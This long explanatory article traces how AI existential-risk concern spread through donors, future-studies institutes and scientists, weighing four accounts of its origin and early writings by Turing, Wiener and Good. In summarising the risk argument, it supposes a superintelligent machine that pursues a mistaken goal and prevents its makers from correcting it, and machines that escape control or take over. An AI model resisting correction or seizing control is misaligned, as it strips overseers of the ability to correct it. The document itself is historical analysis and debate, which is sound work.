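# Technology entrepreneurs, scientists and future-studies institutes in the rise of AI existential-risk concerns

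## The people, the institutes and what counts as a tie

The idea that artificial intelligence could end humanity moved in the 2010s from the margins of philosophy and internet discussion into public debate. A fairly small number of people carried it there: technology entrepreneurs with money to give, well-known scientists, and the staff of a few new research institutes. Many of them gave to the same organisations, founded institutes together, went to the same conferences and in a few cases married one another. These connections can be read as evidence that rich donors manufactured a fear, or that people who already shared a worry found one another.

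### The claim and its vocabulary

The AI risk narrative is the claim that machines much more capable than people could escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. Calling it a narrative does not imply that it is false. In this narrative, engineers build a machine whose abilities exceed their own, and it pursues the goals they gave it, which contain a mistake. By the time they notice, the machine can stop them from correcting it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the core of the argument in one paragraph. Someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a computer to find the answer, killing the person who asked. The machine has no malice, but it treats more computing power as an end rather than a means. Bostrom expanded the argument into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*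 (2015) summarised as a warning of a danger greater than any earlier threat from technology, including nuclear weapons.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could hold. Bostrom reached the concept by sorting risks by how many people they affect (one person, a locality or the whole world) and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk affects the whole world, and its victims cannot recover. In Bostrom's wording, it would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

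The second half of that definition covers much more than extinction. Bostrom considered it an existential disaster if people lived on but never developed into "posthumanity", a condition beyond present human limits. Someone who sees no great loss in staying human would not call that a disaster, so the concept included a particular view of a good future from the beginning. The review *Extinction of the human species* keeps the wider definition, which includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but uses the term only for scenarios that relate to extinction.

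The definition also depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom's first man-made example is the first atomic explosion, because some people feared beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because the people deciding could not be sure. An institute can therefore study an existential risk in good faith and learn afterwards that the disaster was never possible. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways sudden extinction could happen roughly by probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in.

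Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in almost every area, from scientific invention to sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of. Bostrom also argued in the paper that such machines would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

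Three movements or outlooks recur among the people concerned. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond current human biological limits. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how giving and careers can do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A person can hold any one of these without the others, and many effective altruists give only to global health. They overlap on existential risk. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so a longtermist will value even a small cut in its probability very highly, and an effective altruist who accepts that reasoning may conclude that a grant for AI research does more good than a grant for mosquito nets.

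### The institutes and their largest funder

A risk institute is a research centre or nonprofit whose stated purpose is to study or reduce existential risk. Four risk institutes and one funder matter most to the history.

| Organisation | Founded | Place | Founders | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Berkeley, California (in Silicon Valley from 2005) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins | Changed its name in January 2013; active |
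| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | University of Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Active |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Cambridge, Massachusetts; now Campbell, California | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Active |
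| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (funder) | 2014, from a project begun in 2011 | San Francisco | The charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures | Independent from 2017; changed its name in November 2025 |

Two of the institutes became known for their concern about AI but began with other aims. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the arrival of advanced AI and only later came to think it might be dangerous. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) dates FHI's turn to AI to around 2010, after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in general and found the chapter on AI outgrowing the rest. CSER and FLI have always covered other dangers too, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

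The funder's starting date depends on which event one counts. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* begins in 2011 with GiveWell Labs, a joint effort of GiveWell and Good Ventures to look for promising causes of any kind. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became legally independent in 2017.

### The people

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded and directed FHI and wrote *Superintelligence*.
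- Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and led its research on "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay compatible with human interests.
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, co-founded CSER and FLI and invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic.
- Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal, helped to start and pay for the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's yearly conference.
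- Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, paid for FLI's first programme of research grants in 2015.
- Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded FLI.
- Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society, co-founded CSER.
- Stephen Hawking, the physicist, put his name to public warnings about AI in 2014 and 2015.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, came to the subject from inside AI research.
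- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, his wife, set up Good Ventures and were for years Open Philanthropy's main source of money.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, then co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025.

### Five kinds of tie

A tie is a documented link between two people or organizations. Ties differ considerably in what they involve, and treating them all alike makes a network look denser and more purposeful than it may have been.

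Financial ties are the easiest to count. They include gifts, grants and investments. Unlike a donor to an institute, an investor can make a return, as Tallinn does if the AI company he has a stake in gains value. Some funding is also indirect. Musk paid for FLI's first round of grants, part of which went to researchers at FHI, so counting only direct gifts would understate his link to Oxford.

Offices include founding roles, board seats and jobs. GiveWell (2017), on a page it has since updated, reports that Tuna sits on its board and that its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Staff also create ties when they move between institutes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director of CSER, and Sandberg describes the two institutes as "sibling institutes".

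Co-authorship is dated, public evidence that people worked together, though not always on AI risk. In 2005, nine years before FLI existed, Tegmark and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* on how to bound the chance of a doomsday catastrophe, but it was not about AI. Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek addressed AI directly in an April 2014 article, warning readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

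Shared attendance is weaker evidence of a tie. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011 where an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated. He had the chance to read it, but a conference programme doesn't show whether he did or what he thought of it.

Personal relationships, such as friendships and marriages, are probably the most important ties and the least documented. They tend to become public through press reports or voluntary disclosure. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei; Karnofsky's biography at the Carnegie Endowment also mentions the marriage. One person can have several kinds of tie. Karnofsky once led one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, is married to the president of an AI company, and now helps design that company's safety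 policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's short profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. The date of a tie also matters, since Karnofsky's job at Anthropic began in 2025 and cannot explain a grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2015.

### The problem of direction

A tie shows that two parties could have exchanged ideas, but not whether they did or who influenced whom. Suppose a rich donor supports an institute whose director publishes a book on the dangers of AI. The grant record would be the same whether the donor wanted such a book and paid for it, the director had held the view for years and persuaded the donor to fund its spread, or both took the idea from the same novel or email list and would have believed it even if they had never met.

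In accounts that give the order of events, belief often seems to come before money. Tallinn traces his concern to Yudkowsky's writings. According to Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna came to GiveWell in 2011 for guidance on how to give, and the joint project began to explore global catastrophic risks in 2013. That suggests the advisers, rather than the donors, proposed the subject. But this is the funder's own account, and the advisers and donors were closely tied. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the staff as having worked for most of their history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". An outsider can hardly tell whose judgement decided a given grant.

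FHI's history offers evidence both that its arguments attracted money and that money influenced its research. Sandberg writes that the institute's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, so the argument came before most of the money. He also reproduces a complaint from a leaner period that, without unrestricted gifts, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do work it thought less relevant. In that case, academic funding drew researchers away from the questions they cared about most. A sceptic can fairly reply that other kinds of funding could also have influenced the agenda, and that researchers are less likely to notice a pull towards what they already wanted to do.

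The way a funder chooses causes also makes it harder to tell who created a field. Coefficient Giving favours problems that are important, tractable and neglected (few others fund work on them). A funder with that rule will repeatedly enter very small fields early and supply a large share of their money, so it will look like the creator of each field whether or not the idea came first. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security from 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had already hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and it lists AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, among the ideas it helped to start. Both claims can be true if FHI's concerns the idea and Coefficient Giving's concerns the growth of a profession around it. Both also come from organisations describing their own achievements,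 and Sandberg concedes that FHI was often not the only early actor.

FHI also openly pursued field-building, which means spending on fellowships, conferences, forums and institutes to create a research field. Its staff looked for neglected topics, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and drew other people in. Such spending is therefore already known, but evidence is needed on whether it convinced people that AI poses an existential risk or gave salaries and colleagues to people who already believed it.

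Motives are even harder to infer from a payment. Musk's gift to FLI seems to have come from worry about AI, which he had called probably the biggest existential threat a few months earlier. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reports another interpretation, that Musk spoke out and donated to prevent a public backlash that might hold AI back. The date and amount of the gift are consistent with both interpretations.

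Chronology can rule out some explanations. A gift cannot have produced a belief that someone had already published, although it may explain why so many people later heard of that belief. Sources can also disagree about dates. FLI's founding is usually dated to March 2014, before the April article by Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek, but Pueyo's chronology puts it in May, after the article. The order of events has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

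### The kinds of record

The evidence on the direction of influence comes from several kinds of record, each with its own limits. Early writings come first because they show what their authors thought before the large donations arrived. Grant and donation records give amounts, dates and recipients, but any reasons they include were usually written by the donor for publication. Board lists, conference programmes and the signatures on open letters show who had the chance to talk to whom. Emails and testimony from lawsuits and government releases come closer to private motives, but litigants and officials helped decide which of them the public would see. Interviews and fieldwork inside the institutes and funders supply memories and reasons, often from people with a reputation at stake; Sandberg warns that his own history is neither unbiased nor complete. Co-authorship studies and surveys of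 researchers come last. The surveys reach people outside the circle and can show how many scientists with no tie to these donors or institutes share the worry.

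## Four accounts of where the AI risk narrative came from

Critics and defenders of the risk institutes give four accounts of how the AI risk narrative reached the public. Some critics say that rich donors paid for it. Others trace it to the transhumanists of the 1990s, or say that AI companies spread it because it protects their business. Most people inside the institutes remember writers making the argument and persuading some people who had money. Some of these accounts can be true together, because "where it came from" can mean who had the idea, who paid to spread it, or who gains from it now.

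### Donors made it

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI. She counts hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced systems. She traces much of their funding to a few donors with links to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports her funding total as more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "a top down one" and has no grassroots.

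David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her map to make a political accusation in November 2025. He called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed its "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

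The evidence is stronger on what the money bought. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The spending produced people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy and FLI among the funders of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and other newsrooms and pays their salaries. Money has also bought a larger audience. The campaign group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million.

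Weiss-Blatt (2026) thinks the campaign has given its leaders a standing they have not earned. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objects to a documentary that puts Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction, next to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, as though both sides had equal evidence.

*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a philosophical critique, attributes the success of longtermism to its donors. Rich people can shape a debate without telling anyone what to write, because if they fund only the few scholars whose views they like, the public will mostly hear those views. The paper argues that longtermism's moral theory is poor but suits the economic arrangements that made its donors rich. On climate change, for example, the longtermists Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who founded effective altruism, consider clean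 energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements but no deep change in the economy.

Sacks's version is easy to rebut. The poll measured general optimism about AI, and China and the United States differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. For most of the decade, the donors were also trying to influence elite institutions rather than the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes paying online creators as a change of strategy, and ControlAI's founder still complains of a "massive awareness gap". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If the donors were trying to make Americans afraid of extinction, they had had little success by late 2025, and the public had come to distrust AI for other reasons.

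This reply does not refute Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim that money inflated a fringe idea, but some of her own research counts against that claim as a theory of origins. Her Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, collects messages between leading effective altruists to show that the movement recruited people with malaria nets and then steered them towards AI. In 2011 one of them, posting as "utilitymonster", recommended that a careers organisation talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it would eventually bring more people into "the actual plot". The messages may well show that some leaders misled recruits, but they also show that these people believed in AI risk years before Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, made AI safety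 a priority in 2016.

### It descends from transhumanism

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The Extropians were the organised transhumanists of the late 1980s and the 1990s. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, when self-improving machines push technical change beyond human understanding. Cosmists look forward to merging with machines and spreading through space. The Rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky started in 2009, and its members try to reason better and hold truer beliefs.

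DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarizes a 2024 paper, traces the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people across most intellectual tasks, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The link runs through people such as Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues for treating seven outlooks as one because each grew out of earlier ones, the same people appear in several of them, and they share a vision of "posthumans" filling the galaxy.

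Torres also points to an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, which contained a racial slur and a claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the email. Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur but did not withdraw the claim about intelligence.

The thesis explains why people who disagree about whether to build AGI can share the same expectations of it, and why many who warn about AGI have also helped to build it. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AGI, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen regards slowing AI down as a form of murder, since it would delay cures. Both expect AGI to decide whether humanity gets a nearly limitless future. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres lists Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic, and warnings from Musk, Sam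 Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Someone who thinks that utopia depends on AGI, and that a careless builder would ruin it, has a reason to build it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026) also argues that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first".

*Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), a working paper from the University of Antwerp, describes the steps between the Extropians and the present. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' hostility to government embarrassed Bostrom and other transhumanists who wanted academics to take them seriously. In 2002 another transhumanist, James Hughes, advised them to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and emphasise safety and fair access.

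A year later Bostrom published the argument that Gleiberman regards as the movement's guiding idea. It favours caution over speed while keeping the goal of settling space. If people can settle space, every second of delay means the loss of more than 10²⁹ possible lives, but a catastrophe before settlement would prevent all the lives that settlement could make possible. If a settled civilisation would last a billion years, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. Gleiberman calls this move "inoculation", because promoters who admit a technology's dangers first protect it from critics who would rather not build it at all. Effective altruism then made the programme look charitable, which is why she calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism".

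Ozy Brennan, a writer who sympathises with effective altruism, concedes much of this in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that people in Silicon Valley often fail to notice in themselves, and compares the two to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a creed, and plenty of effective altruists accept the danger from AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI mostly expect it well before 2100. The victims would then include billions of people already alive, so the prospect is terrible even without counting Bostrom's 10²⁹ possible lives.

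Even hostile scholars supply evidence that the idea of the runaway machine is older than the movement. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces it to John von Neumann in the 1940s and I. J. Good in the 1960s, while Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s. Gleiberman grants that many people, herself included, share the concern about emerging technologies, though she thinks Bostrom's followers hold it for very different reasons. The thesis therefore explains who founded the institutes, and why they wanted safe AGI rather than no AGI, better than it explains where the fear began.

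### It serves the AI industry

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with tobacco executives. In December 1953 the heads of American cigarette companies met and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, a tactic that other industries copied. In his view, AI executives found a new method, exaggerating future dangers instead of playing down present ones. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, borrowed the language of extinction from a letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic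 had signed. She then praised the industry's voluntary rules, and within months was pushing to weaken the Act.

Kayser-Bril does not think this required a plot. More likely, executives saw that the story worked and pushed it.

Critics in AI ethics argue that the story appeals to powerful people in particular because of who AI harms. As *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarises them, the harms that algorithms already do fall mostly on minorities, and elites can expect little harm from AI short of a disaster that reaches everyone. A commercial version of the argument is that talk of danger advertises the product's power and makes building it look like a duty. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds this pattern in OpenAI's talk of "massive risks". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion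 seventeen days after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI, and calls the timing "not coincidental". The timing is weak evidence, because companies take longer than seventeen days to arrange a funding round of that size.

Some of Kayser-Bril's evidence also needs qualifying. He writes that American government documents from around 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report of October 2016, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct, though it said this should have little effect on current policy. The moratorium letter of 2023 came from FLI, a risk institute, not from the companies.

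Weiss-Blatt dislikes extinction talk as much as he does, but she believes it pushed lawmakers towards regulation. In Techdirt she complains that effective altruists influenced President Biden's order on AI, that their lobbyists celebrated the AI Act, and that they want licences and criminal penalties for developers. Extinction talk is unlikely to have both protected the industry from regulation and been the main pressure for it in the same place at the same time.

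In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements to check whether the biggest businesses spread fear of AI, as they should if it is good for business. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause human extinction, but among the leaders of the very large technology companies Lovely found only Musk saying so plainly. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

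So the claim fails for the industry as a whole but remains possible for a few specialised companies. Altman's case is hard to judge. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. This record is consistent with a sincere change of mind, but also with his having used the fear to attract money and staff and dropped it once he had them.

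Companies' political spending is stronger evidence than their statements. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), began in August 2025 to promote policies friendly to the AI industry. It received more than $140 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. By late October 2026 it had spent $8.16 million against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Brockman's donations and OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it are hard to reconcile with the company's warnings, and they give Kayser-Bril's suspicion some support. But he describes an industry that fights regulation by talking about extinction, whereas the industry's largest campaign treats people who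 talk about extinction as opponents.

A late-2026 dispute concerned a different charge, regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their own industry to suit themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

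There is a case for Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since evaluations and paperwork burden small competitors most, and if every leading company has to wait, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But the proposed delays would fall first on Anthropic and its closest rivals, and a company seeking only protection would not obviously ask for the government to have the power to block its own training runs. Sacks's charge is also incompatible with AlgorithmWatch's charge that companies use talk of extinction to avoid regulation, because a company with that aim should resist binding law, while one seeking capture should ask for it.

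Employees have less to gain from either scheme. In July, more than 1,200 staff of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement, according to Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for support for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which is milder than Pirate Wires's description of it as a request for the White House to slow their companies down. Many signatories own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so simple financial interest does not explain why they signed. Pirate Wires also worries that if their companies go public at high prices, well over $100 billion in pledged equity could become available for philanthropy, and the next large funders of work on AI risk may be people who made their money from AI.

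### The argument persuaded the donors

Defenders of the institutes say the ideas came before the money. In their account, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Good described machines beyond human control long before any rich donor took an interest. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the idea into a detailed argument, which convinced a few wealthy readers. They think those readers' money helped the argument reach far more people but had no effect on how good it was.

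Some of the most useful support comes from critics, who have no reason to flatter the people they write about. Torres, in Salon, agrees with Tallinn's account that Yudkowsky's writings convinced him. Torres also reports that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had contributed to a mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001, and in 2011 called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". Techdirt quotes MacAskill in June 2012 saying that new effective altruists tend to start with global poverty or animal suffering, and that the arguments about existential risk then often convince them. Weiss-Blatt reads this as describing a trap, but a defender can read it as describing people changing their minds.

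But people seldom weigh an argument alone, and someone who hears it repeatedly from people who can also offer jobs, grants and friendship may accept it partly for reasons other than its merits. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organising body, described its recruitment as a funnel and wrote that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage. Sam Hilton, a former community organiser, felt that a careers adviser had "a hidden agenda" to push him towards AI. In the movement's 2017 survey, newcomers typically favoured poverty relief, while AI appealed more to people who had been involved for longer. These examples all come from Techdirt, which selected them to make a case, but they are plausible.

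Money and argument were also linked much earlier than the defenders' account suggests. The Singularity Institute depended on a wealthy couple from its foundation in 2000. Gleiberman shows that by 2002, a decade before effective altruism had a name, it was asking potential donors whether there was "anywhere else where a small donation would do more good". Some of the early writing was therefore also fundraising. But the sums were small and the donors seem to have been believers already, so this weakens the defenders' order of events less than it weakens their picture of an argument developed independently of money.

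### The genetic fallacy

None of the four accounts can settle whether AI is dangerous, because accepting or rejecting a claim based on how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy. It argues that if a movement inherits the guilt of its ancestors, then someone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist is a eugenicist too. The same rule applies to arguments that AI is dangerous. Turing's worry about machines in the 1950s does not show that the worry is correct, and the money behind Leading the Future does not refute people who think the risk is overblown.

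The origins of a belief still have two legitimate uses. One is to explain why the belief spreads. Stamatiadis-Bréhier discusses "political genealogies", histories of the social and political conditions that help a belief spread, in *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked* (2025), and distinguishes explaining a belief's spread from judging whether anyone has good grounds for it. Much of what Weiss-Blatt and Gleiberman have written works better as this kind of history than as a refutation.

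The other use is in weighing testimony when the listener cannot check the evidence behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. An expert would give a warning with probability 80% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. When the expert warns, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The listener then learns that a donor pays the expert, who would have given the same warning with probability 80% whether or not the danger were real. The warning therefore carries no information, and the listener should return to 10% but not go lower, because this warning is not evidence of safety either.

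An argument that the listener can follow and check does not lose value in this way, whoever paid for it. Gebru and Torres make one in the abstract of their paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but that nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics.

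### What each account predicts

The four accounts lead to different predictions about the historical record. If donors created the narrative, large gifts should come before most of its writers took up the idea, and the institutes' conclusions should shift when their funders change. If it descends from transhumanism, people who reject transhumanism should rarely arrive at the same fear independently. If the industry account is right, companies should raise the alarm when they face regulation or need capital, and then oppose rules that would burden them. The defenders need writings dated before the money arrived, donors who can say what persuaded them, and a fair number of people outside the network who agree.

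| Test | Donors made it | It descends from transhumanism | It serves the AI industry | The argument persuaded the donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first, writings or money? | Large gifts come before most authors take up the idea | Transhumanists write first and raise money afterwards | Companies adopt the idea when regulation or fundraising is at stake | Detailed writings, and the donors' own stated worries, come before their gifts |
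| Does the content follow donors' interests? | Yes; conclusions shift with the funders and seldom hurt them | The aim of safe AGI and a posthuman future stays fixed whoever pays | Yes; proposals leave current products alone | No; conclusions survive a change of funder and sometimes cost donors money |
| Do people outside the network reach the same view? | Few do, and mostly after meeting funded work | Few do who reject transhumanism | Few do who have no stake in AI companies | Many do, some of them before the institutes existed |
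| Do companies lobby in line with their warnings? | No clear prediction | Partly; they back safety measures but keep building | No; they warn in public and fight costly rules, or back rules that mainly burden rivals | Those that give warnings accept rules that cost them something |

Dates can be strong evidence against the claim that donors created the idea, but they cannot separate the transhumanist account from the defenders' account, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists and early writers. Only evidence from people outside their circle can do that. The best evidence comes from those who wrote early, because by 2026 few AI researchers can have avoided funded work on the subject, and a researcher who agrees today may have got the idea from it.

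Donors' interests are harder to identify than the table implies. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic. A grant for safety research at AI companies doesn't hurt those investments and may help them, whereas a grant to a group that campaigns for a long halt to AI development could greatly reduce their value. Only the second kind of grant would be evidence against self-interest. Lobbying also has to be judged company by company, because Meta has never made the warnings that OpenAI has made, so its lobbying cannot be inconsistent with them.

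## Writings that set out the danger before the large donations

A fair way to test the claim that donors created the AI risk narrative is to check how much of it was in print before 2015, when large gifts for work on AI risk began. The narrative has three main parts: machines escape human control, they improve themselves faster than people can follow, and humanity dies out. It is incomplete without a reason why machines would do harm, which several early writers left out.

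### From Turing to Joy

The idea is older than computers. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in an article that people were creating their own successors, and he recommended destroying every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline of the idea with that article. Alan Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in one of two talks he gave in 1951. In that talk he reasoned that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. In the other talk, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" but thought people would feel humbled even if that worked. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it, if it came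 at all, within the next thousand years.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant these passages. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks the mockery was partly serious. Turing was partly teasing intellectuals, who he thought would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs. The talks show that the idea of machines taking over was in circulation by 1951, but they are poor evidence that Turing was deeply worried about it.

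The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited as evidence a program that learned checkers by going back over old games and changing the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

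Wiener worried mainly that machines would act faster than people could understand them. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but if that takes longer than the machine needs to act, their criticism comes too late. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong purpose. If a machine learns to fight from war games, and the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, it may win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore argued that people should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, but thought a fast, limited machine was dangerous enough without superintelligence.

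I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument has a gap, because being better than people at design does not guarantee that each improvement will be as large as the last. If every generation adds half as much as the one before (1, then ½, then ¼), the total never passes 2.

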